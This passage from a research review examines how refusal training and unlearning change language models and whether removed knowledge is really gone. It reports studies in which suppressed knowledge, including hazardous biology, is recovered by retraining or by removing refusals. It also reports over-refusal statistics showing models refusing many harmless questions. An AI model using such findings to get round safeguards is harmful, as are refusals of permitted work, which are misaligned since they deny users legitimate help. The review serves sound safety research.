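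*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about facts. It compares pretrained and fully trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on simple true and false statements, including some about cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish translations. The researchers record a model's activations as it reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The model then reads a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", while the researchers replace one piece of its activations at a time with the matching piece from the true statement. If a replacement moves the model's verdict from false towards true, the activations at that location help to carry the fact.

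Training hardly changed the maps of these places. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after training correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked when Du and colleagues moved them into the fully trained one. Moving activations the other way often failed, which suggests that later training adds new ways of representing facts and keeps the old ones. But the pattern associated with refusing differed between the two versions.

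The maps average over many statements and are divided into coarse steps, so they could miss the loss of a single fact. More importantly, the models were free to state the facts tested. The results show that later training as a whole, including refusal training, leaves general knowledge in place, but they don't directly show what happens to facts on subjects that the model has learned not to discuss.

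Research on newer models suggests that the parts responsible for refusals are fairly small. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that as few as 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour, and a 2026 finding by Huang and colleagues that traces this behaviour to 50 attention heads in Llama models. We would expect such results if training had added a control and left most of the network unchanged. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular in this way, but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end, or that later training never alters a model's core reasoning.

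The most direct comparison here on dangerous subjects is *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI. It tested Llama-3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights with and without their refusals. The larger the model, the more additional hazardous biology knowledge it revealed without refusals.

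## What does a model use when it decides to refuse?

A model that refuses only some requests has to tell those requests from the ones it answers. Model A declines questions about international bodies, so when someone asks what year the WHO was founded, it has to connect "WHO" with international bodies. It learned that connection from text, just as it learned the date. A model therefore uses some of what it has learned about a subject to refuse questions about it.

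Recognising the subject, deciding to refuse and knowing the answer are separate. Model B recognises the question and refuses it without knowing the date. Another model might know the date and recognise the subject but answer anyway, because nobody trained it to refuse. A model whose training text never mentioned the WHO might not recognise the subject unless the user spelled out "World Health Organization" and the word "Organization" revealed it.

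### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

To find out how a model represents harm, researchers often average its activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. They call the result a direction because adding it to the activations shifts them from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Subtracting the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones gives a refusal direction. If a model refused every harmful request and nothing else, the two directions would be hard to tell apart, so the most informative cases are the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

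For *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in chat models from the Llama and Qwen families at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that chat software adds. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model refused it. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at first, then those for other refused requests a few tokens later.

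The team also tested whether these directions affect a model's judgement. They asked the model whether each harmless request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". A general push towards refusing can't explain that change, because "Certainly" is how a model starts a helpful reply. Shifting the activations along the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests but usually left the reply at "No". This second result is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusing would favour "No" anyway.

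Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal largely survived further training that weakened the models' refusals. They used it to build a detector that performed about as well as, and sometimes better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests.

*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the harm signal was weak and peaked in the middle layers, whereas the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This separation helps explain how a model can detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes that argument about languages with little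 text online.

### Moral content and the refusal decision

A model might refuse because of a broad sense of right and wrong learned from the stories and arguments in its training text, or because of something much narrower. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates this in four open-weight chat models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

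The study located moral content by comparing activations for morally loaded and neutral texts. In one example pair, a woman either returns the extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake or counts it. Three collections of texts, covering everyday choices, fables and common moral judgements, each gave one moral direction.

Partly trained versions of OLMo-3 are public, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when these directions formed. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was 0.869, and it rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Later preference training and reinforcement learning hardly moved them.

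The refusal direction, by contrast, had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. That model already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, but the direction of that difference had a similarity of only 0.155 to the finished model's refusal direction, about twice what a matched random comparison would likely produce. That similarity did not increase during late pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that later training built most of the refusal decision.

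The study compares the 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content, but 0.999 covers pretraining alone. Comparing it with 0.757 is fairer because that figure also covers the later training, and the gap is still large.

To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson ran OLMo-3 on 42 pairs of matched requests. For example, one request might ask for help managing an employer's money honestly and the other for help stealing it. Reblitz-Richardson copied some of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measured the effect on two signals, one for refusing and one for moral judgement. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of copying all the activations.

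| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

OLMo-3's moral judgements kept changing as the test copied more moral directions, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions did. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse in response to a fairly narrow signal of harm, although its activations contain much more moral information.

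That conclusion is tentative. The 95% interval for the study's direct comparison of judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 is also a poor example of a model that refuses, because it declined only about 17% of the requests with the most clearly harmful purpose, while Llama declined nine out of ten.

The other models don't all fit the same account. In Llama, moral content carried about as much of the effect on refusal (85%) as on judgement (79%). Suppressing Llama's refusal signal also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while suppressing OLMo-3's barely changed its accuracy. The result for Qwen, from 19 pairs, was inconclusive. GPT-OSS appears to rely on harm, but the evidence is only a correlation. It could refuse or comply depending on its written reasoning, which fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the same model settles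 on a refusal gradually as it reasons.

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the "Certainly" or "No" test. Shifting activations along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in a larger Qwen model. In Llama, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that used a random direction as a control. The evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that the harm direction controls their judgements.

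None of these tests measured knowledge of hazardous facts. A model can represent theft as wrong without knowing how to commit it, and it could know a lot about pathogens without representing that knowledge as moral content. The evidence that later training leaves facts in place comes from other work, such as that of Du and colleagues.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model that recognises harm imperfectly will refuse some harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and answer some dangerous ones that look harmless. Model A might refuse to say when The Who formed, because the band's name resembles the abbreviation for the World Health Organization. It might also tell someone that World Health Day commemorates an event in 1948, because the question seems to be about the calendar.

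*Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless request that sound dangerous. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and others use a violent verb with a harmless object, as in "How do I kill a frozen program?"

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes.

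| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 38% | 1% |

Tülu would rank first on a test with only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would rank even higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore argue for testing both harmful and harmless requests. The models they tested are small, and they make no claim about the most capable ones.

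Even when a model refuses only a modest share of harmless requests, they can make up most of its refusals. Suppose one in every thousand requests on these themes is harmful, and a model refuses at Llama's rates. Of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 92 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its refusals would be for harmful requests. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the result would be similar for any subject that mostly attracts students, professionals and the curious.

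Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that a model's activations for wrongly refused requests lie among those for requests it answers. In these cases, better recognition of harm might not reduce over-refusals unless the model also relied on it more when deciding whether to refuse.

Over-refusal can be severe in biology, where harmless and hazardous questions share a lot of vocabulary. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B to refuse questions based on the biology documents released with WMDP. The model then refused 97 of 166 virology questions from MMLU, a general academic test. The more an MMLU question's activations resembled those for WMDP questions, the more likely the model was to refuse it. At the same degree of resemblance,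 it refused MMLU and WMDP questions at the same rate.

The team's alternative trains the model to predict the hazardous answers as well as to refuse. The answers appear in training only after a special marker, which the developer leaves out when the model is in public use. That model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions. To compare models, the team calculates

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

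A selectivity score of 0 means the model refuses harmless and hazardous questions equally often, and 1 means it refuses only hazardous ones. When the models had to write out their answers, those with ordinary refusal training refused 48.2% of harmless questions and 94.7% of hazardous ones, for a selectivity of 0.49. The alternative scored 0.66, but by design it keeps the hazardous answers in the weights, and Lee, Han and Yun say it isn't meant to protect against someone who has the weights.

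### Recognising danger without having read about it

Lee, Han and Yun suggest that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about what it has to refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

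If that holds generally, leaving hazardous material out of the training text could make a model worse at refusing. But every model in this experiment had been through ordinary pretraining, and the less knowledgeable ones had learned wrong answers, which may affect a model quite differently from never being trained on the subject.

Research on toxic language gives a clearer reason for concern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts.

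The models got better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose. They also wrote more toxic language at first, but later training reduced it more effectively. After DPO, the model with 10% toxic data scored 27 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 39 for the model trained only on clean text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced a much smaller difference, 38 versus 39. The benefit was greatest at 10% to 15% toxic data, depending on the method and the test, and shrank beyond that.

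Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related effect with harmful requests. Their model with 1.7 billion weights complied with 38.8% of them when its pretraining text was unfiltered and 43.8% when the team kept only the safest text. The team tested both versions after safety training and then further training on mathematics problems, which eroded their refusals. Adding harmful passages rewritten with explanations of the risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. The team's explanation is that a model must see unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. But keeping only the safest text also narrows what a model learns in general, so lack of exposure to harm may not fully explain the higher compliance.

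Leaving hazardous facts out of training may have different effects from leaving out toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose that exposure during training helps with tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so they expect developers can leave those documents out without the same drawback. They didn't test this on refusals, because their models weren't trained to follow instructions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) offers some indirect support. An unlearning method designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, whereas one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

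Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a model trained without hazardous knowledge recognises and refuses hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 1.8 billion weights on text with the medical content filtered out, then taught the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

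How well a model learned the task depended on how its training text was filtered. A model trained on documents with only the medical words hidden refused health questions twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than recognising toxicity, which often consists of ordinary words used in a hostile way. But filtering made models worse at distinguishing between branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease.

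The same could happen with hazardous biology. A model might learn to refuse questions about everything its developer had filtered out, without being able to tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. If the filter removed a lot of ordinary virology, the model could end up refusing ordinary virology questions too. When one of the filtered medical models did try to answer a health question, it wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, so a model filtered for virology might not have been able to answer those questions well anyway.

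## What tests can tell suppression from removal?

When a model trained without medical text describes bone cysts as bacteria, researchers know the cause because they left that text out. The same mistake is harder to interpret after unlearning, because the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and have learned to answer badly. To tell which, researchers need a definition of removal that doesn't depend on the model's answers, and a way to test real models against it.

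### A formal definition

Deeb and Roger state their test of removal, in which the WHO might have been founded in 1948 or 1949, as a formula. Call the true year *Y*, the weights after the original training θ, and the weights after unlearning *U*(θ). Unlearning has fully removed the information if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

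Suppose there are a thousand worlds, and the WHO began in 1948 in half of them and in 1949 in the other half. In each world, a developer trains a model on that world's documents and then applies the same unlearning method. Training involves chance, so the weights will differ between worlds even if the method removes the date. But if it does remove the date, nobody could use a model's weights, by any means, to identify the year in its world more reliably than by tossing a coin.

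The unit of mutual information is the bit, and a choice between two equally likely years starts with one bit of uncertainty. If some procedure gets the right year out of the weights with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, the weights must contain at least

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits about it. At 90% accuracy, that minimum is 0.53 bits. At 50% it is zero, but zero is only a minimum, and a better procedure might still find the date. This is why recovering an answer can prove that a model has the information, while failing to recover it cannot prove that the information is gone.

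Researchers can't train models in a thousand worlds, so they take many facts from this one and count how many answers a procedure recovers. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong answers, such as the WHO having been founded a million years ago.

Some popular tests don't meet that condition. TOFU is a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) examined a model that had never seen some of these authors. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on new questions that no model had learned. The model could infer much of what it had never read, partly from the style of the other answers. A correct answer about a TOFU author is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers that author.

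### Models with known contents

A test is easier to trust if it gives the right result on models whose contents are known. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built such models from the small models GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem taught each one the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make it forget the cities of 48 of them.

For comparison, Kaleem trained never-taught models in the same way but without those 48 people. Kaleem also made suppressed models by freezing the lower layers and applying unlearning only to the upper ones, so the lower layers still computed whatever they had computed about a person before unlearning. The suppressed models correspond to Model A and the never-taught models to Model B.

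Kaleem scored each test by how well it separated the suppressed model from the never-taught model. The score is the probability that the test gives a higher knowledge rating to the suppressed model on one randomly chosen person of the 48 than to the never-taught model on another. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Yang and Yeung also used invented facts and never-taught models, in 45 combinations of model and training run across five model families. They found that retraining a never-taught model from scratch could typically shift its loss on a given fact by as much as 0.93, so a smaller gap between an unlearned model and a never-taught one may just be noise from retraining.

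Few developers can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison. *Position* (2026) argues that anyone who claims a model has unlearned something should still name a reference model, using the best available substitute if retraining is impossible.

### Refusals and ordinary questions

If a model correctly answers many questions whose answers nobody could guess, it has the information. A refusal or a wrong answer is the weakest evidence of removal, because suppression produces both. In Kaleem's experiment, ordinary questions barely distinguished suppressed models from models that were never taught the information, scoring 0.52 to 0.55.

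The probability a model gives to the right answer reveals more than its top choice does. A model that was never taught a person's birth city should not give the true city an unusually low probability, but every unlearned model in the study gave it an extremely low one. The logarithm of the probability averaged −11.4 in the never-taught version of Qwen3 and about −70 in the suppressed versions. Some of the drop was general damage, since the right answers for people whom no model had learned about also became less probable.

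This signal can show that someone has tampered with how a model handles a subject. It doesn't prove that the fact survived, because a model could give a low probability to every possible city for a person without storing which one was right.

Tests based on outputs can also miss suppression. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the score of each right answer. In 12 of the 45 cases, this happened to bring the answer's probability close to the level of a model never taught the facts, and the suppressed model passed every output-based test although it still knew them.

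### Reworded questions

Unlearning may affect only the wordings used in its training examples. Yang and Yeung used new wordings to test unlearned models that, on the training wordings, closely matched a model never taught the facts. With the new wordings, the unlearned models' loss on those facts was on average 2.82 lower than the never-taught model's, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly finds that unlearning mainly suppressed the phrasing of answers about fictitious authors and left their names largely intact.

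Rewording didn't help in Kaleem's experiment, where it scored only 0.51 to 0.58. One likely reason is that Kaleem counted how often the right city ranked first among 12, whereas Yang and Yeung measured the right answer's probability. That probability can rise a great deal without making the answer rank first. Yang and Yeung's models gave forgotten answers too much probability and Kaleem's gave them too little, although Kaleem describes the two results as the same phenomenon.

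A correct answer to a reworded question proves that the model still has the knowledge only if the new wording doesn't supply the answer. For example, a model can answer "In what year was the WHO founded, if it turned 50 in 1998?" by subtraction. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that a prompt optimised by computer can also carry information about the answers, though less obviously. A negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because it covers only the wordings tried and another might work.

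### Probes of activations

A probe can find a fact in a model's activations even when the model never outputs that fact. In Kaleem's experiment, probes scored 0.81 to 0.91. The logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there, scored 0.88 to 1.00. In the suppressed models, the right city was visible in the frozen layers and disappeared only in the layers above them.

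A positive result may reflect what the probe learned from its training examples. Kaleem guarded against this by testing for knowledge about each person with probes trained without questions about that person.

Negative probe results are less reliable, as tests of two real unlearning methods showed. Representation misdirection (RMU) trains a model so that text on the chosen subject produces scrambled activations. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains it to make its original answers less probable. On Qwen3 after RMU, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, as if the model had never learned the cities. But when Kaleem retrained the model on half of the people it had been trained to forget, it improved on the other half much more than a model that had never been taught about them, with a score of 0.82.

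Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On Qwen3, probes of the last layer scored 0.57 to 0.62 and retraining scored 0.58 to 0.61, so the results are nearly the same. The gap looks large only on a second scale, which compares each model's average with those of reference models, and Kaleem warns that this scale can be unstable for retraining.

Some researchers use "erased" in a weaker sense than Deeb and Roger do. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal state to tell concealed answers from erased ones. An answer counts as erased if nothing done while the model is running brings it back, though the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning may restore some of these answers. By the formal definition, any that it restores were still in the weights.

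### Traces in the weights

The most direct evidence of suppression would be that the weights storing an association haven't changed. Finding such evidence is possible in very small networks. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained toy networks to stop reporting one attribute of their input. The training changed only the final stage and left the encoder, which represents the input, fixed. Returning one set of numbers in the final stage to its old values restored detection of the attribute.

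Researchers rarely know which weights to inspect in a large model. Lee, Bai and colleagues did in GPT-2, where they found the toxic vectors unchanged. Usually, researchers who find no trace of hazardous knowledge can't conclude that it was removed, because nobody knows how to read such a trace.

How far activations move is also a poor guide to whether knowledge was removed, because they can move a long way and still carry the same information. Kaleem tested a rule from an earlier, unpublished version of the study. The rule counted unlearning as specific to the forgotten people if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for other people. A procedure that provably erases everything a linear probe could read failed this test on GPT-2, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40. A suppressed version of Qwen3, with 27 of its 28 layers untouched, passed with a ratio of 1.60.

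### Speed of relearning

If some knowledge has survived, a model should need less training to recover it than a model that never had it would need to learn it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues used this reasoning in their plot-twist experiment.

A relearning test needs a comparison model because, as Deeb and Roger point out, knowing only that a model relearned something in 50 steps doesn't show whether it recovered old knowledge or learned new facts quickly. The comparison model also has to match the tested model in other respects, such as related knowledge. A model that has lost the WHO's founding date but knows the history of the United Nations might learn the date faster than a model that has read nothing about either. Faster relearning shows that something useful remains, but that could be the surrounding knowledge instead of the fact.

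Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune. Such a model might be slow to relearn a date that is still in its weights.

### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger avoid much of this ambiguity by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. Suppose a model no longer gives the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) or the year Pac-Man came out (1980). A researcher retrains it on the king's date, and it then gives the right year for Pac-Man. Nobody could work out the Pac-Man date from the king's, so it must have been in the weights already. The retraining only undid a general tendency to withhold dates.

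In practice the test uses hundreds of facts, split at random into a training set *T* and a held-out set *V*. The facts must be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, along with everything else in the training data, still couldn't realistically guess the last. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* after retraining / accuracy of the original model on *V* after retraining

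The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format may change its score too.

In an invented example with four-option questions, blind guessing scores 25%. After retraining on *T*, the original model scores 70% on *V*. The unlearned model scores 27% before retraining, as if it lacked the knowledge, and 64% afterwards. The recovery rate is 64/70, or 91%.

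That figure includes correct guesses. The unlearned model is 39 points above chance and the original is 45 points above it, so the recovery rate above chance is 39/45, or 87%. The correction matters more when the model recovers little. A model that still scored 25%, the chance level, after retraining would have an uncorrected recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%, despite recovering nothing.

The remaining possibility is that the retraining taught the answers. To test this, the researcher gives the same retraining to a control model that was never taught the material, and it reaches 28%. Retraining therefore explains about 3 points of the unlearned model's score, and nearly all the rest must come from what was already in its weights. If the control had reached 60%, the unlearned model's 64% would have been very weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

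Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it couldn't have known about. Without a control, a researcher could have mistaken that improvement for the recovery of hidden knowledge.

### What Deeb and Roger found

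Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B and found similar results with other models. They used four collections of facts.

| Collection | Example | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Pac-Man came out in 1980 | Pretraining |
| MMLU | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining |
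| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 (invented) | Fine-tuning |

For the third collection, they removed WMDP's skill-based questions and any that seemed to overlap, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten broad categories that shared little information, and put whole categories into *T* or *V*. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and held out 157.

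They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts while continuing it on text the model should keep:

loss = −(loss on facts to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

A larger α protects the model's other knowledge more. The second method was RMU, and the third, random incorrect answers, trained the model on false statements such as "The WHO was founded in 1949". Unlearning used ordinary prose, while retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by making the model worse at one format.

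Unlearning is useful only if the model still works, so the main results come from versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to keep. RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts considerably, and training on random incorrect answers lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on everything the model had learned in pretraining back to at least 88% of the original model's, whichever method Deeb and Roger had used. Some of that 88% is luck, as in the invented example, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

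In one series of RMU runs on the Years collection, Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had fallen to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten information, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, where the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so 35% is close to no recovery. An earlier version of the study reported that these birthdays were recovered too, but its list accidentally gave some names two different dates. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the error, and correcting it changed the result.

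They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make the facts easier to remove. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. Kaleem's study of birth cities and Yang and Yeung's study of invented facts both have this weakness. Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so the 88% result is more relevant.

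### A model built to hide what it knows

Retraining on some facts might fail to bring back others if a model hides each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case, a model that had to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others'. They first taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half.

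The model's accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to hide and was 82% on those it was supposed to keep. After retraining on some of the hidden birthdays, it scored 83% on the others. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays in the same way. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining could not have taught the answers.

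Hiding facts in this way took many more attempts than uncovering them. But the design confined the hiding to one half of the network, and real unlearning might spread it more widely. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Kaleem's results also suggest that the test has limited sensitivity. A version of it scored 0.65 to 0.80 on the suppressed models, which were known to still contain the information. That is clearly better than chance but well short of perfect.

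A low recovery rate is therefore stronger evidence of removal than a refusal or a failed probe, but it isn't proof. The test also works only for independent facts, where learning some doesn't help a model infer the others. Programming skill, for example, can't be divided this way, so retraining a model on some programming problems would help it solve others even if the original skill had been removed. This is a serious limitation because hazardous knowledge often involves skill.

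Deeb and Roger add that safety may not require full removal, since information that is hard enough to reach could be harmless in practice. But they point out that researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard such information is to reach.

### Multiple-choice artefacts

Much of this evidence depends on multiple-choice scores, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, according to *Deep Ignorance*. Question writers often make the correct option more careful and detailed than the wrong ones, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology.

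O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently at random. The team removed those 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust set. Their own model with no safeguards scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. Even their model trained on heavily filtered text scored 49% on the removed questions.

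Some correct answers in that experiment may come from knowledge rather than shortcuts. If only one of the four options is a true statement about viruses, a model that knows virology may pick it without seeing the question. The robust set therefore probably leaves out some questions that measure knowledge, along with those that reward test-taking tricks.

A model can also appear to recover knowledge when it has only learned a shortcut. Retraining on multiple-choice questions might teach it to favour long answers, which could raise its score on held-out questions about facts it never learned. A never-taught control would learn the same shortcut, so its score would rise too. If the control in the invented example had scored 46% instead of 28%, the recovery rate above the control would be (64 − 46)/(70 − 46), or 75%, instead of 86%.

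The result also depends on how a multiple-choice test is scored. A researcher can look at which letter the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and found that many seemed to recover their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO. Retraining can therefore restore a model's familiarity with choosing between lettered options without restoring its ability to produce the answer.

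O'Brien and colleagues also tested the model without showing it the list of options, by measuring the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length. They dropped 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer. The other 1,076 are harder in this format because the model can't compare the options and eliminate the unlikely ones.

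## Do unlearning methods remove what refusal training leaves?

After unlearning, Deeb and Roger retrained their models on some of the missing facts, and most of the supposedly unlearned knowledge came back. They tested three unlearning methods, and researchers have since proposed many more, including several meant to survive retraining. Most methods raise the loss on unwanted text, disturb the model's representation of a subject, or train a new model to imitate an unlearned one. The training objective always concerns outputs or activations, so a model can meet it without losing the knowledge.

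### Raising the loss on unwanted text

Gradient difference, one of Deeb and Roger's three methods, raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. Suppose a model completes "The WHO dates from" with "1948" 90% of the time. Cutting that probability to 0.1% raises the loss from about 0.1 to 6.9. A small change in the last few layers could do this by lowering the score of "1948", even if the earlier layers still retrieve the date.

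The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the answer has disappeared, which can damage the rest of the model. Some methods aim for a milder result. NPO makes the original answers less probable but uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far training goes. Entropy maximisation trains the model to give all tokens equal probability after unwanted text, so "1948" becomes no more probable than "bicycle".

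Unlearning can fail even when it trains a model toward the best target available, the outputs of a model that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the English-only model's, on both Korean and English text. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because the ability was still in its weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

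### Disturbing the representation of a subject

RMU works on activations at chosen layers. As Atil and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified form, the loss is

‖new activations − *c***u**‖² on unwanted text + α × ‖new activations − old activations‖² on other text

Here **u** is a random direction fixed before training, *c* sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. Training can lower the first term by teaching the network to recognise the subject and push its activations strongly towards **u**. Later layers then receive noise, but the weights that hold the facts may be unchanged. Circuit breaking, a related method, trains the network to make its activations for harmful content perpendicular to the original ones. It can also leave the facts in the weights, so further training may make the activations usable again.

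Unlearning that disrupts how a model responds to a subject's vocabulary can also affect harmless questions. Shankar and colleagues describe findings that unlearning can turn words from the unwanted text into triggers that spoil the model's answers whenever those words appear. A model that had unlearned the WHO's founding date this way might garble its answer when asked where the WHO has its headquarters.

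RMU's results also vary between models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained ability into a score from 0 to 1. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30.

### Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one

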